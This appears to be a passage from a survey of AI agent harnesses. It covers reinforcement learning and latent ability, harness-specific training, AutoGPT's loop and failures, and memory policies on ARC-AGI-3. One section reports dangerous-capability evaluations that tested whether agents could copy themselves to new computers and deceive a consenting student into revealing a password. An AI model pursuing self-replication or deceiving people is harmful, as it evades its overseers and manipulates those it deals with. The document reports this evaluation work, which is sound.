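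Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what most base models saw in training, so it is hard to say what counts as new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training tiny models, with 100 million weights, entirely on artificial word problems. The models first learned problems that take 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning then improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128, in line with Yue and colleagues' result. But when the reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and also on problems with 15 to 20, where the models had almost always failed before reinforcement learning. The largest gain was 42 points. A solution counted only if every step was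 correct, so guessing can't explain the gains.

In a second experiment, the team varied how much of a model's early training data consisted of a particular kind of story, such as one about a zoo. When such stories made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning on them failed. With 1%, it worked, even on the longest problems. So reinforcement learning can extend what a model does, at least in this small artificial setting, if the model has the basic skills and the training problems are just beyond what it can usually solve.

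Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for new abilities in tool use. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts with up to five searches each. On 100 questions that need two searches in order, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality, the untrained model solved 77 and the trained one solved 81, having gained five and lost one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. TheTRAINED model also gained five and lost one on questions that need two separate searches. The two results together are less likely to be due to chance, but the effect is small. On mathematics without tools, the model gained three problems and lost three.

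Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, addressed the dispute without changing the base model's weights. Their program repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and accepts or rejects each change in a way that favours answers to which the model assigns high probability as a whole. It needs no checker and returns one answer per question, but it generates much more text. They report scores that rival those of the same models after reinforcement learning. Since the weights never changed, the base models must already have had the abilities that the sampler brought out.

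For mathematics and programming of the kind common in the early training data, this training seems mostly to make latent capability reliable. The controlled experiments make it unlikely that this holds everywhere. The largest public model in these comparisons has 32 billion weights, so they don't show what much longer training does to the largest commercial systems.

### What became of the prompts

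A prompt that asks for reasoning helps less once a model reasons without being told to. Medprompt, which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2023, was one of the most elaborate prompting methods for a fixed model. For each medical exam question, it found similar questions with known answers and added them to GPT-4's prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 had written for them. As in STaR, it kept only reasoning that reached the right answer. It then asked the question several times with the answer options shuffled and took the most common answer.

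In a follow-up, *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori and colleagues found that an early version of o1 with a plain prompt did better than GPT-4 with the full Medprompt method. Adding worked examples to o1's prompt lowered its score. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction to think step by step on a range of models, and found that it made reasoning models slower with little or no gain in accuracy.

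Training can build parts of a harness into a model in the same way. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes models that learned from their own work inside a harness, such as a loop that drafts an answer, retrieves similar cases and checks the draft against them. After training, the models did as well or better without the harness. On a test about criminal charges, restoring the loop could interfere, because the retrieved cases often pointed to an obvious but wrong charge.

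### Models trained for one harness

Developers of coding models now train them on records of work done inside a particular harness. For models with public weights, the harness is usually OpenHands, which is open-source and made for programming. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested such models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 bugs. The table shows two models trained in OpenHands, each below the model it came from.

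| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, before coding training | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, before coding training | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |

The Nebius model's score falls 29 points, from a published 49.7% in OpenHands to 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that offers only a command line. Thangarajah and colleagues measured the lower score themselves. SWE-Lego loses even more in OpenCode, but the cause is trivial. It writes commands in a format that OpenCode can't read, so in most runs the harness carried out no commands.

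Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the spread to training, because the original models' scores vary by fewer points. The contrast is weaker in relative terms, since even before any coding training, Qwen3-32B scores nearly three quarters lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. Much of the gain from training also extends to scaffolds not used in training. SWE-Lego gained about 24 points in OpenHands and 30 in mini-swe-agent, which it had not trained in. The Nebius model, however, gained 24.5 points in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-swe-agent.

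They attribute the loss to the model learning planning patterns specific to its training harness, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, along with the programming. Asking two of the models to write a plan before starting raised their scores by only about 2 points, so the lack of an explicit plan accounts for little of the loss. Training in several harnesses helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Orchard* (2026) reports that a model trained in two harnesses still did substantially worse in a third.

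A trained model can depend on its harness in other ways. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), further training raised a coding model's score by 3.4 points in Claude Code but lowered it by 0.4 in a version of OpenHands. In *JoMoHa* (2026), a model trained with a harness on simulated household tasks got worse at working without it. Its success rate without the harness fell from 82.5% to 48.0% during training, the opposite of what happened in *Training with Harnesses*. The training method evidently affects whether a model learns to work without the harness or comes to rely on it.

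In other comparisons, performance depends much less on the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared Claude Code with mini-SWE-agent on four models and found that scores differed by 0.2 points on average, though the best harness changed from model to model. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), models with higher average scores varied less across seven harnesses. The largest losses in Thangarajah and colleagues' results come from fairly small models with narrow extra training, so they may overstate the problem for the strongest models.

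Anyone can still put a fixed model in a different harness, but the resulting change in score has become harder to interpret. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) separates what a harness makes possible from how well the current model uses it, whereas a test with fixed weights measures the two together. A trained model could fail most of its tasks when the same choices were presented differently, even though the best action at every step was unchanged. Some new harnesses lowered a fixed model's score but proved better than the old one once the model had trained in them. Yang and colleagues designed SWE-agent's commands to suit the model in 2024, but developers now also train models to suit the commands. A low score in an unfamiliar harness may therefore reflect a lack of practice there more than a lack of programming ability.

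## AutoGPT and the agent loop

Before developers trained models to work inside a harness, many people hoped that a harness alone could turn a chatbot into an independent worker. The best-known attempt was AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, released on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue it. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes a program that can "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Within weeks it was the most popular project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

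### How the loop worked

AutoGPT repeated five steps:

1. The program writes a prompt containing the goal, the available commands and a record of what has happened so far.
2. GPT-4 replies in a fixed format, with thoughts, reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan, a remark for the user and one command.
3. The program runs the command, which might search the web or write to a file.
4. The program adds the command and its result to the record, and may also save them in a file or database.
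5. The program writes a new prompt from the updated record, and GPT-4 produces its next thoughts.

A walk-through by Grootendorst describes the format of the reply, and Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's guide to such programs, describes the contents of the prompt. The record held only as much history as would fit in the model's input.

When Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, tried the program on a question about investments, GPT-4's first thought was that it needed information on the state of the financial market, and it proposed a Google search. A log in doutv's *Explain Auto GPT* shows a round that followed a search and only saved the results to a file. The text reads like a careful assistant's notes: GPT-4 proposed saving the results because its short-term memory was limited, planned to choose a descriptive file name, and warned itself against cluttering the file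 system.

Grootendorst traces the format to ReAct, a method from the previous autumn whose name stands for reasoning and acting. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) left PaLM's weights fixed and gave it a few worked examples in which thoughts alternate with actions and their results. Actions, such as looking up a Wikipedia page, return new information. Thoughts only add the model's own reasoning to the prompt, where it can guide the next action.

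ReAct did well on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, with tasks such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. Yao and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt, and PaLM solved 71% of the games with the best one. When they removed the thoughts from the examples and kept the actions, the best version reached 45%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% that PaLM reached by chain of thought without access to Wikipedia. When using ReAct, PaLM often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

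ReAct gave the model a much narrower job than AutoGPT did. For HotpotQA, the model had three commands and a limit of seven steps, and its prompts contained examples of the same kind of task. AutoGPT accepted any goal, so its prompt could hardly include matching examples. This difference may have mattered a great deal. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct succeeds because the examples closely resemble the test task, and reports that changes as small as a synonym could disrupt it. That resemblance can't fully explain the ALFWorld result, because Yao and colleagues compared prompts built from the same examples with and without thoughts. But it does suggest why a method that worked in a simulated house might not work on whatever goal a user typed in.

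### What people expected in 2023

Much of the excitement was about what GPT-4 itself could do with a program around it. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, called AutoGPT "the next frontier of prompt engineering", according to one of the posts from that April that Christian collected. A reader commenting on *On AutoGPT*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, went much further. The commenter thought that poor access to information and a lack of long-term memory were holding GPT-4 back, and that AutoGPT eased both problems. Once its makers had learned to weed out bad actions and costs had come down, "we'll probably have a full-on AGI on our hands". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.)

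In *On AutoGPT*, Mowshowitz was more doubtful about the near term. He could find almost nothing the program had accomplished, and he predicted that it would remain "severely limited" and useful mainly for bounded tasks with clear parts. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, also observed in its newsletter that such agents planned poorly and repeated their mistakes. But Mowshowitz thought the tendency to get caught in loops was "easy enough to fix", and he expected several large jumps in capability as people improved the programs around the model.

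Mowshowitz also predicted that "GPT-5 versions of these systems will be much more robust ..." Sarah Constantin, whose argument he summarises, doubted that even later models would become truly dangerous agents in the 2020s, and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. She argued that they would need to understand cause and effect, and to have goals that survive a change in how they represent the world. Mowshowitz replied that years of tinkering with wrappers could probably supply stable goals, and that the profit motive would ensure that people tried.

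### Tests of GPT-4 agents

ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, ran one of the first careful tests of such agents. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents with a loop much like AutoGPT's, three using versions of GPT-4 and one using Anthropic's Claude. They wanted to know how close such agents were to being able to earn money, copy themselves to new computers and adapt to setbacks without help. They tested each agent on 12 tasks that they judged easier than doing those things.

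The best agent completed four of the 12 tasks: finding a password in a set of files, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The other three agents completed one or two each, for a total of 9 successes in 48 runs. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a usable Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture. People watched the runs and overrode the models' refusals, so refusals do not explain these failures.

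*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) included AutoGPT among the systems it tested from the start. The benchmark has 466 questions that need web searches and file reading, divided into three levels. Level 1 questions took human annotators up to about five steps, level 2 questions took between five and ten, and level 3 questions could take many more. One of the team worked at AutoGPT, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it.

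| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, using GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

AutoGPT solved about one of the 245 level 2 questions, fewer than GPT-4 managed from memory. In Mialon and colleagues' results, AutoGPT scored higher than plain GPT-4 at level 1, although they describe its performance there as disappointing by comparison. It averaged 7.6 minutes per level 1 question, slightly longer than a person. GPT-4 did far better when a person picked its tools for each question, which suggests that deciding what to do next was a large part of AutoGPT's difficulty. Mialon and colleagues also suspected that AutoGPT's prompt and settings contributed to its poor results, so a better loop might have scored higher even at the time.

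*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether agents could use websites. The researchers built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store, and wrote 812 tasks. In one, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route between them on a map, and write the route into a file in a software project. A program then checks whether the file is correct. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the models were poor at exploring and at recovering from failure.

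### Why long runs went wrong

Kinniment and colleagues' notes on the runs show a few recurring problems, the most obvious of which is repetition. For one of the four agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended with the model repeating the same thing. A failed command usually leaves the prompt almost unchanged except for another copy of the command, and a model trained to continue text may well continue that pattern. Yao and colleagues suspected that always taking the most probable next token made repetition worse, and Kinniment and colleagues' agents also chose tokens this way because they ran at temperature 0. Detecting a repeated command is easier for a harness than suggesting a better one.

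Agents also lost information they needed later. One created a Bitcoin wallet and then could not work out how to access its credentials. Some agents could hand part of a task to a new copy of the model, which started with no record of the earlier work. The first copy often left out essential details such as account passwords, apparently without accounting for the fact that the new copy would not have them.

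Other runs failed because the agent didn't correct an early mistake. In a test of whether an agent could trick a consenting student into revealing a password, one agent researched a different person with the same name and used what it found to personalise its message. The run lasted more than a hundred actions, but the agent never fixed the mistake. Agents also misread error messages. One decided that its login details for the phone service were invalid when the problem was something else.

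Even rare mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose a task takes n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The chance of finishing is pⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) if each step is 95% reliable, and about 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
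| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent with 95% success per step has an even chance of finishing a task of 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing one of 69 steps. The four-point gain would look minor on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks about five times as long with the same chance of success.

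Real agents don't fit this formula exactly, because a mistake need not be fatal. If a step goes wrong with probability e, and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

Ignoring the extra steps that repairs take, an agent that makes mistakes on 5% of its steps but fixes four in five of them finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time, the same as an agent that makes mistakes on 1% of its steps and fixes none. People also open wrong pages, but they presumably do well on GAIA's long questions because they notice and go back.

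Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. An agent that is repeating a failing command has much less than a 95% chance of getting the next step right, and one that has researched the wrong person can do every later step well and still fail. The steps are not independent in either case, so recovering from a mistake can matter as much as accuracy at each step. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents recovered best when an error message was informative. A harness can make these messages more informative. SWE-agent, for example, checks the syntax of each edit, rejects faulty ones, and shows the model why.

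### The same models in later harnesses

Mowshowitz expected that tinkering would soon show which tasks were hard for the model itself and which only needed a better program around it. Over the next two years, researchers in effect tested this by putting GPT-4 into better harnesses. The table combines results already given with figures from *WebOperator* (2025) for WebArena and *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) for the GAIA questions whose answers are secret.

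| Benchmark | Model | Earlier set-up | Later harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4 | 14.41% | 35.5% (AWM) |
| GAIA, secret answers | GPT-4 | 5.0% (AutoGPT) | 24.25% (FRIDAY) |
| SWE-bench Lite | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.67% (no loop) | 18.00% (SWE-agent) |

On WebArena, another harness, AgentOccam, reached 45.7% with GPT-4 Turbo. These large gains show that the first agents left much of GPT-4's ability unused. They may overstate the effect of the harness a little, because OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4 with different weights under the same name, and the later designers had the benchmarks available while building their harnesses.

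The best designs also tended to give the model less freedom than AutoGPT had. SWE-agent and Agentless, two programs used on SWE-bench, are built to fix bugs rather than to pursue any goal. SWE-agent gives the model commands made for that job. Agentless replaces the open-ended loop with fixed stages in which a GPT-4-class model finds the fault, writes repairs and chooses among them.

Even in the better harnesses, GPT-4 remained far behind people and could do only short tasks. METR now summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its January 2026 table lists GPT-4's horizon as 3.5 minutes. This figure also depends on a harness, but the GAIA results roughly agree with it. FRIDAY, a much better harness, multiplied GPT-4's average score by nearly five, but GPT-4 still answered only 41% of the level 1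 questions, which take people about seven minutes, and 6% of the level 3 questions, which take about 18.

Newer models do much better without unusual harnesses. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on GAIA's 165 public questions in two general-purpose harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 62.8% in one, and Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the other. GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4 despite its name, scored about 50% in both. The answers to these questions are public, so some may have found their way into training data, and the scores aren't strictly comparable with those on the secret set. But leaked answers are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 24% and more than 60%. For programming, the loop can now be very plain, since mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code in *What Does a Harness Buy?*

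Training had shown promise from the start. Yao and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, much as STaR trains a model on its own correct solutions. ReAct was the worst of four methods on these models when they were only prompted, but the best after training. The trained model with 62 billion weights beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-weight version. Kinniment and colleagues saw a smaller sign that training helped, since the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an earlier version that had received less training to be helpful. They predicted that further training would produce much better agents, even if it did not aim at autonomy.

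Contrary to expectations, wrappers did not make GPT-4 itself a general autonomous agent. Better wrappers did bring the jumps that Mowshowitz foresaw, but mostly on particular kinds of task, and they did not make the model reliable on long tasks. His prediction about GPT-5 has held up much better, at least on robustness. Newer models run in essentially the same loop as in 2023, but they choose better steps and recover from more of their mistakes. It is hard to say how much of this comes from practice in such loops and how much from better training in general, because developers improved both at once. The Qwen coding models in the last section show that practice alone can improve a model a lot. Constantin's doubts remain unresolved, because success at web searches and bug fixes doesn't show that a model has the stable goals she had in mind.

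## What a harness lets a model remember

The agents of 2023 often lost information they needed. What an agent can remember depends on its harness. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The two harnesses differ mainly in what they carry over from one move to the next.

### The games and the score

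In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things, then use them on later levels, which combine ideas from earlier ones.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the rest secret and uses 55 of them to test commercial models. It calls these 55 "semi-private" because the models run on other companies' servers and the games might leak. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize included only games that at least two people finished on their first attempt.

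The score compares the model's number of actions with that of a typical first-time human player. For each level that the model completes, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*,

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap of 1.15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, since each level's weight is its number. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a model that clears only the first two scores at most 3/21, or 14.3%, however quickly it plays.

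Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for any length of time between moves. But a rule it discovered on level 2 may not be visible on level 5. If it has forgotten the rule, it must experiment again, and every experiment lowers its score.

### Four ways to handle a full context

Written out as text, one screen takes at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell. ARC Prize's original harness kept up to 175,000 characters of history, which is room for 42 screens at most, and for fewer when a move sets off an animation. A game can easily take 200 moves. The harness therefore needs a policy for what to keep, and there are four common ones:

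- Truncation drops the oldest turns.
- Compaction has the model write a summary, which then replaces the old turns.
- A note-taking instruction invites the model to put anything it wants to remember into its visible reply.
- Reasoning replay sends back the private chain of thought that the model wrote before its earlier moves.

A harness can combine these methods. Notes work poorly with truncation alone, because truncation removes old replies too, so a note survives only if the model keeps copying it into new replies. Astra did this well, and invented a compact shorthand for its notes, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, load and direction.

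Replay matters for reasoning models because they do most of their work in text the user never sees. A harness that saves only the visible reply keeps the move and perhaps a short comment, but loses the reasoning behind the move. Some companies let a harness send the private reasoning back in encrypted form, which their own servers can decrypt.

ARC Prize's Standard harness uses truncation and the note-taking instruction, and it discards private reasoning. Its Provider Adapter uses each company's own features for compaction and reasoning replay.

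### Scores with and without the model's earlier reasoning

The Provider Adapter followed a complaint from OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. As the history grew, Sol also lost access to its oldest moves.

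In July 2026 OpenAI ran Sol on the public games with reasoning replay and compaction, both of which it already used in its own products. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says Sol wrote fewer tokens partly because it thought for less time before each move, since it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale.

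OpenAI tested its own model and reported only the combined effect of the two settings. ARC Prize provided independent support in September, when it ran GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses on the semi-private games. The table, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, shows the score and cost of each run. Reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands) |
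|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26 | $17 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37 | $18 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41 | $19 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48 | $19 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38 | $21 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50 | $23 |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, as one would expect if it had to reconstruct the game at every move. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score, and even the run with effort set to none scored 34 points higher than the best Standard run. At that setting the model should have had little or no private reasoning to replay, so compaction probably accounts for most of the 61.5-point difference between the two harnesses in the bottom row.

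In the Standard column, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. But ARC Prize makes only one run per setting, so some of the difference may be chance.

### Keeping the history in a file

A harness can also store the history outside the model's input. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, describes a harness that writes every board to a log file. The model, Claude Opus 5, can search the log, write and run Python scripts, and check its ideas before it commits to a list of moves. The harness starts a new conversation for each round of planning, so the files serve as the model's memory.

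Strands contrasts its 99.95% with the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's own test. The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure, and the two tests differed in much more than memory. Opus 5 had code tools in Strands's test but not in ARC Prize's. ARC Prize's human testers had no code tools either, which is why it treats results with such tools as the joint performance of a model and its tools. The games probably differed too, since Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set, while the 30.16% comes from the semi-private set.

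A high score on public games is weaker evidence because harness designers can study the games. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on them. It is also unclear which set is harder. The April 2026 paper describes the public games as easier, but they are harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one, which fits the paper better. The claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is also weaker because it compares Sol's 38.3% on public games with Opus 5's semi-private score.

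### When forgetting costs success

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, used an artificial task to find out when truncation does harm. Early in each episode, the model sees a fact. Enough routine steps follow to push the fact out of a history truncated to 24,000 tokens. The model must then choose among ten options, and it needs the fact to tell which is right. Only one of the task's two versions gives the model a lookup command, which takes a step and shows the fact again.

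With the full history, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost reasoning model, chose correctly in all 200 episodes of each version. With truncation and no lookup, it was right in 15 of 200 (7.5%), about what guessing would achieve. When it could look the fact up, it was again right in all 200 despite the truncation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same contrast under truncation, with 0 successes without lookup and 200 with it. It scored 0 instead of the 20 or so expected from guessing because it did not guess.

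A model can't use a fact that is no longer in its input, so the failures without a lookup command were inevitable, as Lencevicius acknowledges. The successes with the command are more informative, because Luna evidently detected that a fact was missing and retrieved it, using the command 201 times in 200 episodes.

Lencevicius also tried two remedies on Luna when no lookup was available. The note-taking instruction raised success from 7.5% to 28.5%. Luna kept the fact in its notes in only 21.5% of episodes, but it answered correctly in all of those. Combining summaries with notes worked better. Luna then succeeded in 92% of episodes where it had worked the fact out from clues, but in only 43% of those where it had simply been shown the fact. This difference suggests that a model writing a summary may leave out details whose importance isn't yet clear, but the evidence is tentative because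 Lencevicius had not originally planned the comparison.

Truncation didn't save money either. Luna used 10 to 16% fewer tokens with it but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much. Its provider charges a tenth of the usual price for input that repeats the start of an earlier request, and dropping the oldest turns changes that start.

### Which policy closes the gap

To find out which part of the Provider Adapter matters most, Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games, changing the Standard harness one component at a time. He first replaced truncation with summaries, then removed the note-taking instruction, and finally added reasoning replay, which completed the Provider Adapter.

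| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation and notes (Standard) | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summaries and notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summaries only | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Summaries and replay (Provider Adapter) | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

The gap between the means in the first and last rows is 62.59 points. Summaries with notes closed 86% of it without replay. Removing the notes reopened 43% of the gap, and replay then closed 57% of the original gap. Notes and replay seem to partly substitute for each other, since both preserve conclusions the model has reached.

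These percentages are very uncertain because each figure in the table comes from one run. Two runs of FT09 with the Standard harness scored 58.17 and 18.11, even though nothing changed between them. The estimate for replay is especially uncertain. An earlier run of FT09 with summaries only had scored 71.43 when it failed because the model ran out of room to write its summary. Lencevicius raised the limit and ran the game again, and the table uses the second run, which scored 18.06. Using the earlier run instead would lower replay's share from 57% to 35%.

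The last step doesn't completely isolate the effect of replay either, because it also changed the conversation format. Gemini sometimes returned a reply with no usable move when the format was plain text, but never did with the Provider Adapter. Lencevicius also chose games with a large known gap between the two harnesses, so the effect on a typical game is likely to be smaller.

The evidence that replacing truncation helps is stronger than the evidence for how the benefit divides between notes and replay. On SB26, all three harnesses with summaries scored 100, while the Standard harness scored 5. Better memory has limits, though. On R11L, Gemini cleared only two of the six levels in every harness, although all ten people who tried the game in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* finished it.

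If lost memory causes the gap, the harnesses should differ most late in a game, when the history no longer fits in the window. ARC Prize's runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on all 25 public games roughly fit this. Of the levels it reached among the first two, the model cleared 83% with the Standard harness and 94% with the Provider Adapter. From level 4 onwards, it cleared 58% and 84%. Lencevicius warns that these rates mostly reflect where each run stopped, since a run ends at the first level the model fails.

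### Where memory should matter most

The experiments suggest that how a harness handles a full context should matter a lot when the agent needs information it can't see again, as in a game with hidden rules or a long conversation where a customer mentioned something once. The effect should be small when the agent can reread what it needs, as it usually can in programming. SWE-agent could shorten all but the latest results to one line because the model could reopen a file or rerun a test.

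Other studies that Lencevicius cites give some indirect support. Fan and colleagues compared five ways of managing context in coding agents and found that adding a way to recover removed text did not improve accuracy, which is expected if the agent can reread the files anyway. The close match between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent in *What Does a Harness Buy?* is also consistent with this. The Strands harness applies the same idea to games by logging moves, which would otherwise be lost, to a file that the model can reread.

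In the household game ALFWorld, Mehta and Datta found that dropping old turns lowered success from 56.7% to 22.0%, even though an agent can usually walk back to a cupboard and look inside again. Looking again uses up steps, and an agent that has forgotten which cupboards it searched may keep returning to the same ones. Being able to look again may therefore help only if it takes few steps and the agent knows what it is missing. Both conditions held for the lookup command in Lencevicius's task.

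### The dispute over the right harness

ARC Prize kept its harness minimal to measure the model's general ability, without help from people who know the benchmark, and to test every company's model under the same conditions. In early tests, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses rely on their designers' insights and don't transfer to new games.

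OpenAI objects that the minimal harness tests its models under conditions its users rarely encounter. The company trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. OpenAI thinks tests should use the same settings as the product.

The evidence about handcrafted harnesses doesn't answer this objection, because reasoning replay and compaction contain no knowledge of the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he would exclude harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The Standard harness also has a parity problem, because it disadvantages models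 trained to rely on earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, but people sometimes mix them up. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did this too. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, still a very large gain for the newer model. The November 2026 version of ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness: 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 30.16% for Opus 5, 35.00% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99.95% for GPT-6. A reader who took that column as a record of model progress would credit Astra with about 37 points that it gained only when the harness changed.

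## Automatic optimization of prompts and harnesses

People designed nearly all the prompts and harnesses described so far by reading through the failures, guessing at a cause, changing the program and running the tests again. But a harness is ordinary code, and current models write code well, so a model can do much of this work. Several research groups now use programs to search for the prompt or harness that makes a fixed model perform best.

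### The search loop

Most of these methods run some version of one loop:

1. Start with a working prompt or harness and a set of development tasks, whose scores the search may use.
2. Have a model, called the optimiser, propose a change.
3. Run the changed version on the development tasks.
4. Read the scores and the traces, which are step-by-step logs of each run.
5. Keep the change if the results are better, or go back to the old version.
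6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The goal is to find

H* = argmax over H of E[score(M, H, x)], with M fixed.

Here M is the model, H is a harness, x is a task, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness in the model's output. "Argmax" means the H that gives the highest average. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in nearly this form and adds a limit on the number of evaluations. The search can only estimate the average from its development tasks, so a fair test needs tasks held out from the search.

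The traces can be very long. In Chen, Lu, Zhao and colleagues' *HarnessX* (2026), one round on 103 GAIA questions produced about 10 million tokens of traces, which the system condensed to about 10,000 before the optimiser proposed a change. Systems also differ in how they decide whether to accept a change. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent makes minimal changes to its own harness, then runs regression tests to check that what worked before still works.

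### From prompts to whole programs

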